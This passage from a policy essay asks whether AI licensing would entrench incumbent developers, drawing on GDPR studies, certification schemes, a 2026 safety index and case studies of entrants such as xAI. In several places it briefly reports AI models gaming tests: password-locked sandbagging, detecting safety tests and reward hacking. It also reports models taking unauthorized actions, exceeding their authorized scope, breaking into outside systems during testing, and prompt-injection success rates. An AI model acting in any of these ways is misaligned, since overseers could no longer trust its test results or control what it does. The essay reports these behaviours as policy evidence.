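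### Did the companies want protection?

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, compared the campaign for AI rules to Prohibition. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it was ruining the country, while bootleggers stood to make money selling it illegally. According to Confino's *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’ that want to regulate* (2023), Andreessen likened the big AI companies to the bootleggers and said they wanted "a government-protected cartel." His firm declined to say which companies he meant.

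In a post of October 29, 2023, which DailyAI reproduced, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry." If the charge is about licensing, it fits Altman much better than the other two, because Amodei had asked for mandatory tests and Google had opposed a new AI agency. But LeCun was worried about any rule that would restrict open research, whether or not it involved a license.

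Andrew Ng, who according to SiliconANGLE (2023) taught Altman machine learning at Stanford, made a similar charge in his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. He wrote that large companies were hyping fear of AI to get licensing or heavy reporting duties that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. He thought some people promoting these fears were sincere.

These critics mostly inferred the motive from who stood to gain. A remark by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gives their view a little more support. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), he said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason" as competition for keeping the company's research secret. This is good evidence that OpenAI worried about rivals, but weaker evidence of why it wanted licensing, which Altman proposed separately while saying he didn't want to slow down small startups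 or open-source projects.

The accusers had financial interests too. Andreessen invested in AI startups and sat on the board of Meta, which employed LeCun and gave its model weights away. Their interests don't make them wrong, but if a financial stake discredits Altman's argument for licensing, it also discredits their arguments against it.

Some supporters of licensing had much less to gain. Marcus, who wanted an agency to review AI the way drugs are reviewed, was a critic of OpenAI. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (Zhang, 2024) notes that the legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale proposed licenses for high-risk AI. Florian Douetteau, who ran the software company Dataiku, also welcomed Altman's idea (AIwire, *Altman's Suggestion for AI Licenses Draws Mixed Response*, 2023). A frontier license wouldn't have protected Dataiku from competitors,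 and might have raised the price of the models it used.

Their support shows that there were reasons to want a license other than market share, but not which reasons moved OpenAI. Andreessen's comparison also allows for sincere supporters. LeCun himself offered a second explanation, a "superiority complex" that leads companies to think only they can develop AI safely (The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*). People with that complex could be sincere and still write rules that suit themselves.

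Critics kept accusing AI companies of using safety fears to limit competition after the companies stopped asking for a license. When Anthropic reported a large cyberattack that AI had carried out with little human help, LeCun accused the company of using questionable research to frighten lawmakers into restricting open models. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused it of a regulatory capture strategy based on "fear-mongering," The Decoder reported. But a company that had found a real danger would also have published it. In 2026, models from several developers broke into outside systems during testing, which makes it harder to treat every such warning as a lobbying tactic.

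### Would a license have kept rivals out?

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, gave the fullest account of how a license might protect incumbents. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) responded to the licensing scheme of Anderljung and colleagues. He argued that while a new company waited for a development license, incumbents could use their own models to produce training data, improve their methods and build the next generation. Outsiders would have only a restricted service such as ChatGPT, without access to the weights. An entrant that waited six months for permission could therefore end up more than six months behind.

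Howard also feared that people who wanted power would try to control the licensing board, because it would decide who could build what might become the most powerful technology in the world. This is close to the regulatory capture that Marcus had warned the Senate about. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, uses the term more loosely and says that lobbying for a license could itself count as capture. They expected a successful campaign to give the companies more power in later policy debates, because the companies could dismiss critics as outsiders who didn't understand the technology.

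A standards-based license leaves a board less room for favoritism, since the board must approve anyone who meets the requirements. But in 2023, the people who knew most about testing frontier models probably worked for the companies that built them, and those companies could have recommended requirements that matched what they already did. A company's motive matters most when the requirements are being written, because a company seeking protection could try to write it into the rules.

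Narayanan and Kapoor also thought a license would be unenforceable, because malicious developers would ignore it and training was getting cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, for example, the compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 44. Howard made the same objection and pointed out that volunteers could train a model by pooling the graphics chips in their gaming computers.

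The objections that a license would be easy to evade and that it would let a few companies dominate the market can both be right only if the license binds some developers and not others. A company that wants investors, business customers and a public website can't easily operate in secret, so it would have to comply. A criminal group or a loose network of volunteers might not comply, but it wouldn't compete with OpenAI for large contracts. Weak enforcement would therefore undermine the safety case for a license more than it would reduce the license's effect on lawful competition.

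Zhang compares a license with a prohibition that the government enforces after a product launches. Under the prohibition, a company can launch a chatbot but faces a penalty if the chatbot produces unlawful content. Under a license, the company must first show that the service is fair and accurate enough. Zhang considers the license the worse barrier because its standard for approval is more rigid, and expects licensing to entrench incumbents.

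As the comparison suggests, licensing burdens new companies more than a prohibition does, even when the two rules are set to cost the same on average. Suppose a license costs $10 million, and a company that breaks the prohibition has a 10% chance of a $100 million fine. For a company that can pay the whole fine, the average cost is $10 million either way. But a startup with $30 million in assets can't pay more than $30 million, so the prohibition costs it at most $3 million on average. The startup would also pay the fine only after it had a chance to earn revenue, while the full license fee is due beforehand.

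This is also an argument for the license, because a fine won't make a startup careful enough if it can cause far more harm than it can pay for. Zhang would rely on competition instead, arguing that users will leave a chatbot that insults or misleads them. That is plausible for the content risks he writes about, though he concedes that markets handle privacy and copyright less well. But competition doesn't work for the dangers that frontier licenses target, because someone whose computer is hacked with an AI model isn't the developer's customer and can't switch to a competitor.

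Supporters of licensing replied that a threshold would spare small developers, but it wouldn't spare one that tried to reach the frontier, and neither would Altman's exemption for startups. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that a compute threshold was "perhaps" more feasible than licensing every model. They thought it would work for a few years at most, because many companies would then be able to afford to build models of the same capability. If so, it would protect the incumbents from those companies for no more than a few years.

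### How large would the protection have been?

Training a frontier model was already too expensive for most companies in 2023. Alex Ratner, who ran the AI company Snorkel, called Altman's proposal "self-serving" and warned that regulation would lock in the lead of the technology giants, AIwire reported. But the giants already had that lead without licensing. If lack of capital had kept out 99 of 100 possible entrants, a license requirement could have kept out at most one more.

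The critics disagreed about how high this barrier was. Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that Falcon, one of the best open models at the time, cost less than $1 million to train on 384 chips over two months. Howard estimated that joining the leaders would cost around $100 million, which he thought thousands of large companies could afford. If the cost had stayed at that level, a license could have been the main obstacle for many of them. Staying at the frontier now costs billions of dollars a year, and the published estimates of compliance costs are a tiny fraction of that.

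A regulator could still stop a company that could easily afford the paperwork by refusing or delaying its license, as in the entry model, but the protection would depend on which companies were stopped. Anthropic and Google were both developing frontier models in 2023 and had the money and staff to meet almost any standard that OpenAI could meet. A license open to every qualified applicant would not have protected OpenAI from either company for long, unless the regulator treated them unfairly.

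Licensing would have imposed obligations on OpenAI too. The company with the most capable model usually reaches a new danger first, so it may have to satisfy a regulator that has never judged such a model before. Companies that follow can learn from that review. Zhang, too, expects licensing to impose harsher duties on incumbents while also entrenching them.

Licensing could have given the companies a lot of protection from open-weight models. Ng, LeCun and Andreessen all thought that the big companies wanted to be rid of free competitors, and licensing could have restricted even a competitor as large as Meta. A standard might require a developer to check its customers' identities or to withdraw a dangerous model. Meta could afford to do both, but it could not do either for weights that anyone could download, so it would have had to keep its best models closed. Customers might then have lost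 a free alternative even if the number of frontier developers stayed the same, and companies that sold closed models could have charged more.

How much more would depend on whether the standard still allowed open weights for low-risk models, as Anderljung and colleagues' scheme did, and whether the law also kept out foreign open-weight models.

Andreessen cited the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, as a law that protected incumbents. He said bank lawyers and lobbyists had helped write it and that the same giant banks still dominated the industry. They had also dominated it before the law, so their continued dominance doesn't show how many competitors the law kept out. Researchers have measured the effects of another rule more carefully, but they disagree about the results.

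### Did the GDPR drive apps out of the market?

The General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, is the European Union's main privacy law. Since May 25, 2018, it has required companies that handle the personal data of people in the EU to protect that data and to respect certain rights, such as the right to have it erased. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever is higher. Like a standards-based license, the GDPR sets the same basic duties for any number of companies, but companies don't need permission before they launch a product.

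*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between July 2016 and October 2019. It found that more than a third of the available apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and that the rate of new app releases then fell by 47.2%.

Their theory explains why a rule can be harder on a new product than on an existing one. Suppose an app costs €10,000 to develop, and a privacy law adds €2,000 in costs and reduces the app's revenue by €1,000. A new app is now worth developing only if it would be expected to earn at least €13,000 without the law, up from €10,000. The owner of an existing app has already spent the first €10,000, so the app is worth keeping if it would have earned more than €3,000 from now on without the law. The owner also knows roughly what the app earns, while the developer of a new one has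 to guess.

Developers are bad at predicting which apps will succeed, so the apps that never appeared included some good ones. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. Janßen and colleagues used a model of demand and entry to estimate that the law would eventually reduce consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay, by 32%.

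They also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. Among the difficulties of complying, 85% mentioned administrative burdens and 48% additional costs. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished app. The survey missed developers who had left the business, so it may understate the damage.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) argued that Google, not the GDPR, had removed many of the apps. In December 2017, Google announced that apps would have to support newer versions of Android, and in 2018 it began its first large purge of outdated apps. The number of apps in Google's store fell by 116,654 in one day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. By the end of April, it had fallen by about half a million. Apple's App Store had no comparable collapse. It lost roughly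 a tenth of its apps over the quarters after the law took effect, but it had declined at a similar rate before then.

Apple isn't a perfect comparison, because the GDPR applied to its apps too. Apple also charged developers $99 a year, while Google charged a single fee of $25, so Apple had probably lost most of its abandoned apps already and had few left. The law could therefore have cleared out neglected apps mainly on Google's store. Still, if the law had made a third of actively maintained apps unprofitable, the number of apps on Apple's store should have fallen more than it did.

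A similar objection applies to the finding about new apps, since Google tightened its review of apps and changed its search results in the same period. Janßen and colleagues considered changes in Google's policies and concluded that they came too early or too late to explain the exits, but the Oxford researchers say Janßen's team overlooked the purge. The survey is the better evidence that the law itself had some effect. Only one developer in seven removed an app, however, so the figure of a third of all apps disappearing is probably too high.

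### Did websites turn to the largest vendors?

A second study, *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, tracked which vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used to show advertisements, measure traffic and share content. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the websites' use of vendors fell by 15% for visitors from the EU. The websites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, so market concentration rose by 17%. The usual measure of concentration, the sum of squared market shares, would rise by about that much if a market of seven equal companies shrank to six.

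Most of the increase came from vendors that used personal data, and companies owned by Google and Facebook gained share. An earlier version by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020) attributes this to the websites' choice of vendors rather than to changes in their visitors' behavior. In a presentation of the work, Johnson and colleagues suggested that big vendors can spread the cost of compliance over more sales and hire more lawyers, and that websites may also prefer them because their products are better. The study measures market shares, so it doesn't show how many vendors closed.

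The change was mostly temporary. By the end of 2018, overall vendor use and concentration had returned to about their earlier levels, according to a working paper by Johnson and colleagues. The effect persisted among advertising vendors, the category that regulators watched most closely.

### From small firms to frontier developers

The figures for apps are weak evidence of how many frontier developers a license would remove. Millions of apps earned so little that even a few days of legal work could make them not worth keeping. No frontier developer is in that position, so there is no reason to expect a third of the industry to disappear. The advantage for existing products is more likely to apply to frontier AI, though it would last longer if companies were licensed than if every new model needed its own license.

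The vendor study is more relevant because it covers businesses choosing suppliers. Banks that buy AI models may also prefer a company they know, although a license could reassure them about a newer one. The effect persisted among advertising vendors, which is a warning for AI because a regulator would watch a handful of frontier developers at least as closely as those vendors were watched.

Neither study can measure the effect of requiring permission in advance. An app developer who was unsure about the GDPR could launch anyway and risk a fine, and a website could try a new vendor without an official's approval. A frontier developer that needed a license could not go ahead until it had met the standard.

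## Could developers meet the standards?

The number of developers that licensing removes depends mostly on how strict the standard is. The effect can range from removing nobody, if every developer already meets the standard, to a ban, if none can.

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI model will read. The AI safety startup Gray Swan published test results for leading models in December 2026, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best result, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. The worst was 94.3%, for an open-weight model from Nvidia. A license based on this test would have excluded all of these models or none of them, depending on whether it allowed a success rate of 2% or 95%.

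A limit so strict that no developer could meet it would act as a ban, though it might not remain one for long. The first company to meet the limit would be the only licensed developer until a second one did. Beyond some point, stricter limits may also add little safety. Guha and colleagues cite evidence from licensed occupations that service quality improves less and less as requirements get tougher.

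### What could a license test?

A regulator could test whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. A test can show that a model has such a capability, but a low score doesn't rule it out, because the testers may not have found the right prompt or the model may perform worse in tests than in use. *Certified Safe* notes that a developer could "password-lock" a model so that it imitates a weaker one until someone enters a password. Volkswagen did something similar with 11 million vehicles that reduced their emissions only during laboratory tests. Test results can also mislead when the developer is honest. OpenAI has said that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a Decoder story summarized on AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* page.

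The regulator would also have to measure what a model adds to the information people already have. Guha and colleagues looked up pandemic pathogens on Wikipedia and found pointers much like those chatbots had given students at MIT. Their comparison used chatbots from 2023, so it is weak evidence about the danger of later models. But it shows that a proper test needs a comparison group without the model, which makes testing slower and more expensive.

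Security is easier to inspect, because the regulator examines buildings, networks and staff. *Certified Safe* would certify data centers up to a security level defined by the attackers they can resist. It cites research by RAND, a think tank, which found that current practices were inadequate and that even large investments might not stop the best-resourced states. Requiring protection from ordinary criminals would probably exclude few frontier developers, but requiring protection from every foreign government might exclude all of them. Employees are also a risk, and Zvi reported in *AI #190* in October 2026 that OpenAI had caught one planting a physical bug.

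Licensing could also require a test of how well developers control their agents, which are models that act on their own over many steps. Gray Swan measured reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time and two Anthropic models 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Differences that large are probably real. A pass mark would be harder to justify, because nobody knows how a rate in 25 artificial scenarios translates to ordinary use. If the rate stayed the same, a model at 0.8% would still cheat on 8,000 of every million tasks. Developers could also train their models on the scenarios once these became public.

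A company's risk management is the easiest thing to check. An inspector can find out whether the company has a written safety policy, an outside auditor and an official with the power to stop a release. But these don't show whether the company's model is safe.

### The dispute over feasibility

Guha and colleagues doubt that a regulator could write good standards for general-purpose models. A crash test works because it imitates real car accidents. A foundation model has no single intended use, so its developer can't say in advance what the equivalent of a crash would be.

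There is some precedent in medicine. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 950 medical devices containing AI by August 2024, starting in 1995. It has also begun exploring advance approval for certain future updates, which would make frequent changes less of a problem. But each of these devices has a known purpose, and the agency's usual pace would be too slow for frontier AI. The median review of a standard drug application took 10.1 months in 2018. If only one frontier developer had to wait that long, it would drop out of the group within nine months of the best model. Reviews were far slower around 1990, but researchers think the FDA may have sped them up partly by accepting weaker evidence.

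According to Stanford HAI, establishing an agency and its standards would take months, if not years. If the licensing requirement took effect before the standards existed, no developer could qualify. Congress could exempt models already on sale, but then only the incumbents could sell models while the agency developed its tests.

*Certified Safe*, by Cole Salvador, is more optimistic. It adapts the process that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to certify new airplane designs, and divides an AI model's development into five phases:

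1. The developer discusses its plans with the agency and reports how much compute it will use. Only projects above 10^26 FLOP continue.
2. The developer applies for permission to train. It describes the model, the training schedule, the safety measures and the security of its data centers, and predicts how capable the model will be at several points during training.
3. While the model trains, the agency compares its test scores with the predictions, and can order a pause if the model is far more capable than expected. The agency and the developer also agree on a list of requirements for release and on experiments to check each one.
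4. The developer runs the experiments. If the model meets every requirement, the agency lets the developer release it under stated conditions.
5. The agency monitors the model after release and can order a recall.

The scheme combines a development license with a deployment license, and before training ends, the developer would learn what the finished AI model has to do. In the model of market entry, that kind of guidance made a fifth company more likely to enter.

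The list of requirements is the hardest part. *Certified Safe* calls for each requirement to be specific and demonstrable by experiment, like the FAA's rule that emergency lights must keep working for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. It also says the list should cover every serious danger. These aims conflict because nobody can write a specific test for a danger that nobody has thought of.

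A long list of requirements is also risky for the applicant. A company with a 95% chance of meeting each of ten independent requirements has only a 60% chance of meeting all ten. In the entry model, a refusal risk above about 13% was enough to stop a fifth company from training a model that needed a deployment license. To stay below that, the company would need about a 98.6% chance of meeting each requirement. Airplane makers face longer lists (the Airbus A380 had 32 special conditions on top of the standard rules), but they can usually fix a fault and test again. If an AI developer could do the same, the main risk would be delay.

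*Certified Safe* also draws on *An FDA for AI?* (2024), in which Daniel Carpenter, who has written a book about the FDA, and Carson Ezell examine whether this kind of regulation suits frontier AI. According to *Certified Safe*, they raise two of the main difficulties. The first is that AI creates new kinds of risk, so nobody can be sure that a list of requirements is complete. The second is that the regulator depends on experimental data that the applicant could falsify. Carpenter and Ezell call the seriousness of such obstacles "an empirical question." Salvador thinks the agency could partly guard against false data by repeating a secret sample of the tests.

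Salvador sorts twelve practical obstacles by how hard they would be to overcome. Five are "deep," meaning that the scheme could fail unless much more research is done. These include completing the list of requirements and proving that a model meets them. Salvador rates the burden on small and new companies as only "shallow," or readily solvable.

That rating looks too optimistic, because the scheme gives experienced applicants several advantages. The agency would decide how closely to supervise a project partly by how mature the company is and how well it knows the process. Capability predictions draw on a company's earlier models, which a new developer doesn't have. A developer that overestimates its model's capabilities pays for security it doesn't need, while underestimating them risks a pause in training. Subsidies could pay for the extra work but couldn't supply the missing experience.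 The agency could allow newcomers wider margins of error, as *Certified Safe* suggests for unusually novel models.

The physicist Steven Koonin thinks governments can regulate how people use AI but not the development of more capable models, because the knowledge is public, anyone can buy computing power, and institutions in dozens of countries do the research. This fairly describes AI research in general, but only a handful of companies compete at the frontier. His objection is stronger against a license required by only one country, since some of those companies are Chinese.

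### Would the incumbents have passed?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison of company safety practices. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic got a C+ overall, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta came fourth, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The table uses the Future of Life Institute's grades in each area to count how many of the nine companies would pass at three different marks. The institute did not design the grades as a licensing test, but they show how much the result depends on the pass mark.

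| Area | D− or better | C− or better | B− or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Current harms | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Safety frameworks | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Existential safety | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Information sharing | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| All six areas | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All except existential safety | 4 | 3 | 0 |

If the pass mark were D− in every area, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would qualify and the other six companies would not. If it were C−, none would qualify. Most of the difference is due to grades for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of far more capable AI. If that area were excluded, the same three companies would pass at C−, and none would pass at B−.

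The grades are limited evidence. The institute published the pause letter that Marcus signed in 2023, and its reviewers may be stricter than a government would be. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform. Google, for example, ranked third, but one of its models did worse on reward hacking than xAI's.

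The grades also reflect what companies did when no license was at stake. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in about half a year. The Future of Life Institute reports that five companies published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Several of the companies that failed had no published framework and could write one in weeks if their business depended on it.

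The leaders also had gaps that a licensing agency would probably have asked them to close. OpenAI's leadership could override its own safety advisory group, and at Google DeepMind it was unclear who could stop a release without the executives' agreement. Anthropic used qualitative thresholds where the reviewers wanted numbers. All three companies and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development unilaterally if their models approached a danger limit, and some made pausing depend on what competitors did. A license that required such a promise would have excluded all four under their mid-2026 policies. But they would have had less reason to refuse the requirement, because it would also have bound their American rivals.

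Applicants would also have needed evidence about particular models. Large developers already publish much of this in system cards, which describe a model's capabilities, risks and test results. OpenAI issued one for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google released a safety report with Gemini 4 Argon. So the paperwork would have been easy for large developers. But they run most of these tests themselves, and a favorable report doesn't guarantee that the model will behave well.

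In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that their models had taken unauthorized actions. A standard that allowed no such actions would have stopped some of the most advanced models from four large American developers. It would also have rewarded companies for monitoring less, because a developer that monitors its agents carefully finds more misbehavior than one that doesn't. An agency would therefore have to judge how a company detected and responded to an incident, as well as whether one occurred.

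In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, Reuters reported. This suggests that an incumbent's tests can be strict enough to fail its own product. By November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Zvi's *AI #195*, and that model later had the lowest reward-hacking rate in Gray Swan's tests. Failing a licensing test might likewise have delayed OpenAI by a month or two without removing it from the market.

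### Which standards would separate incumbents from entrants?

Requiring written policies, incident reports and an outside auditor would probably not give incumbents a lasting advantage. They have a head start, but a new company with enough money to train a frontier model can hire people to put these in place.

Tests of model behavior would separate careful developers from careless ones, but a developer's size does not reliably predict how careful it is. Nvidia and Google, two of the largest companies in the industry, each had a model near the bottom in one of Gray Swan's tests. These standards would be hardest for open-weight developers to meet, since open models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones.

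A high security standard would favor companies with a lot of money, which are mostly incumbents. Even an entrant that rented a certified data center would have to secure its own offices and staff. Requirements that depend on a track record would put entrants at the greatest disadvantage, because a company can't buy a track record. An agency could reduce that disadvantage by judging only the model and the company's current state.

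Medical devices offer some evidence of how demanding approval rules affect market entry. Guha and colleagues cite a study which found that new high-risk devices the FDA approved between 2001 and 2018 faced meaningful competition only from incumbents. Such devices are expensive to develop even without a review, so the study doesn't show how much the approval process contributed to the lack of competition from new companies. The records of the companies that entered frontier AI between 2023 and 2025 are a more direct test.

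### Would a regulator refuse a very large incumbent?

A regulator would probably refuse or delay a large incumbent's model but would be very reluctant to shut the company down. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in 2026 the US government got OpenAI to limit the preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" and asked Anthropic to restrict two models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9.

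Aviation shows both the power and the weakness of a regulator that depends on a few large companies. *Certified Safe* reports that Boeing persuaded the FAA in 2014 to exempt the 737 MAX from a requirement, and hid what it knew about unsafe systems during certification. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion, and in 2024 the FAA grounded another version of the plane until inspectors had checked it. Boeing remained in business. To show that certification works, *Certified Safe* notes that American commercial aviation has had only two deaths since 2010, but that figure excludes both 737 MAX crashes because they happened abroad.

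An AI regulator would have similar reasons to be lenient. Businesses and government agencies would depend on the incumbents' models, and officials would worry about falling behind China. Refusing to approve a new model is easier than revoking a company's license, because customers can keep using the old model.

If every incumbent failed, the government would be more likely to lower the standard than to close the industry. In practice, the standard would then settle near what the best two or three companies could achieve, and might rise as they improved. Entrants would have to match the leaders' safety and come close to their capabilities.

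## Which entrants of 2023 to 2025 would a license have stopped?

Five of nine well-known newcomers to frontier AI between 2023 and 2025 came within nine months of the best model: xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Microsoft. A standards-based US license would most likely have stopped none of the five from developing frontier models. A strict license might have stopped one. It could also have closed much of the American market to DeepSeek and Moonshot, but neither would have needed American permission to keep training models.

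### Three possible licenses

Suppose one of three licensing laws had taken effect in January 2024, each open to every company that met its conditions.

A company needs the GPT-4 license to release a general-purpose model in the United States if the model is at least as capable as GPT-4. The license's conditions, taken from the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, mostly require the company to set up programs for managing risks, testing models and reporting incidents.

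The compute license has the same conditions but covers only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A company needs it before a training run passes that threshold.

The strict license covers the same models as the GPT-4 license and adds two conditions for every release. An outside auditor must confirm that the company can protect an unreleased model from a well-funded criminal group, and the company must publish its tests for dangerous capabilities. It may publish the weights if the tests show no severe risk.

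We also assume that the agency had its standards ready on the first day and decided every application within three months. This favors the entrants, since Stanford HAI expected an agency to need months or years to get started.

### The nine entrants

Four of the nine were startups founded in 2023. Elon Musk started xAI in March and raised about $12 billion for it in 2024. Former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that already owned thousands of Nvidia chips, and took no outside money. Alibaba was an investor in Moonshot, which is based in Beijing.

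Three American startups came later. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, which planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe AI far more capable than people. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, announced Thinking Machines in February 2025. Two former Google DeepMind researchers founded Reflection AI in 2024. The company began with coding tools, then raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open-weight frontier models.

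Amazon had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI, before they built large models of their own. Amazon announced its Nova models in December 2024. Microsoft put the people it had hired from Inflection in charge of a new AI division, and in August 2025 it previewed its first large model, MAI-1.

| Company | Founded | Home | Money raised by end of 2025 | Main model and training compute | Safety documents at release | Weights published |
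|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | March 2023 | US | Over $20 billion, including debt | Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP | None; model card six weeks later | Only for older models |
| Mistral | April 2023 | France | About €2.8 billion | Mistral Large 2, 2.1 × 10^25 | No frontier safety policy | Yes, for research |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | China | None from outside | V3, about 3 × 10^24 | Technical report; no frontier safety policy | Yes |
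| Moonshot | March 2023 | China | Over $1 billion | Kimi K2, about 3 × 10^24 | No frontier safety policy | Yes |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | US and Israel | $3 billion | None released by end of 2025 | None | No |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | US | $2 billion | None released by end of 2025 | None | No |
| Reflection AI | 2024 | US | About $2.1 billion | No frontier model by end of 2025 | None | Planned |
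| Amazon | Nova models, December 2024 | US | Own funds | Nova, unknown | Model card | No |
| Microsoft | AI division, March 2024 | US | Own funds | MAI-1, unknown | Company-wide safety policy | Only for small models |

The funding figures are rounded sums of the investments that companies announced or the press reported. The compute figures for xAI and Mistral come from Epoch AI. Those for DeepSeek and Moonshot use a common rule of thumb that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token (a fragment of a word) in the training data. DeepSeek's V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

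Frontier safety policies set out which AI capabilities a company considers dangerous and what it will do about them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with such policies as of December 2025. The list included xAI, Amazon and Microsoft but not the other six entrants. One of those six, Mistral, had promised at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to publish a policy.

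### What each license would have done

In the table below, "stopped" means a company could not lawfully release its model in the United States for at least a year, and "delayed" means a shorter wait. The verdicts are estimates that assume the company makes some effort to comply.

| Company | GPT-4 license | Compute license | Strict license | Main reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Delayed by weeks | Delayed by weeks at most | Delayed by months | Plenty of money, late safety work | Medium |
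| Mistral | Delayed by weeks | Untouched | Delayed by months, perhaps stopped | Little time to prepare; could still sell in Europe | Medium |
| DeepSeek | US service delayed or stopped | Untouched | US service stopped | Weak safeguards; trains outside US jurisdiction | High for training, medium for US service |
| Moonshot | US service delayed or stopped | Untouched | US service stopped | Trains outside US jurisdiction; open weights | High for training, medium for US service |
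| Safe Superintelligence | Untouched | Untouched or delayed by weeks | Untouched | Nothing to release | Low |
| Thinking Machines | Delayed by weeks | Probably untouched | Delayed by months | Experienced staff, no record as a company | Low |
| Reflection AI | Delayed by weeks | Probably untouched | Delayed by months, perhaps stopped | Plan to publish weights | Low |
| Amazon | Untouched | Untouched | Delayed by weeks | Existing security and legal staff | Medium |
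| Microsoft | Untouched | Untouched | Delayed by weeks | Existing security and legal staff | Medium |

The compute license has the least effect because it covers so few models. Of the entrants whose compute is known or can be estimated, only xAI passed the 10^26 threshold. Epoch AI's figures for Mistral are rough, but Mistral Large 2 would have been below half the threshold even if it had used twice as much compute as estimated.

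The GPT-4 license would have been most inconvenient for Mistral, which released its first model of roughly that class, Mistral Large, in late February 2024. If Mistral had applied on January 1 and waited three months, its United States launch would have been about five weeks late. xAI released its first such model, Grok-2, that August, and DeepSeek released V3 in December.

The two licenses that apply at release probably would not have stopped Safe Superintelligence, because it planned no release for years. They would therefore have missed a company that was openly trying to build the most dangerous kind of model. This gap led Anderljung and colleagues to consider requiring a license before training.

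### xAI, a fast builder with late paperwork

xAI's data center in Memphis, called Colossus, is the best evidence of how quickly a rich entrant can catch up. According to NVIDIA (2024), which supplied the chips, the two companies built it with 100,000 processors in 122 days, and training began 19 days after the first rack of equipment arrived. Fortune (2024) carried Musk's announcement that the chips had come online around the start of September 2024. Construction must therefore have begun around early May.

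If each chip had performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its theoretical maximum, all 100,000 would have reached 10^26 operations in 29 days. xAI would therefore have needed the compute license by about October. If it had applied in May and the review had taken three months, it would have had an answer in August, and the review would not have delayed its training.

A slower agency would have delayed xAI. If the review had taken 10.1 months, the median for standard drug applications in 2018, the answer would have come in March 2025, and xAI would have had to stay below the threshold for about five months. Leaving the chips idle for that long would have cost about $750 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per chip, though xAI could have reduced the loss by training smaller models. A company that takes two years to build a data center could have waited for the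 same review during construction at no cost, so slow licensing removes the advantage of building quickly.

xAI might also have been the agency's first customer. Its Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data with an estimate above 10^26 FLOP. An OpenAI or Google model without an estimate may have got there earlier, but an entrant could easily have been the company that had to take an untested procedure through for everyone else.

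The GPT-4 and compute licenses both require a risk management program, which xAI was slow to produce. It had promised one in Seoul in May 2024. On February 10, 2025, xAI (2025) published a draft for "future models not currently in development" and promised an update within three months. The draft therefore did not cover Grok-3, which xAI released a week later and which was then the most compute-intensive model in Epoch AI's data. *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed when the May deadline passed. xAI published its final framework on August 20, 102 days late.

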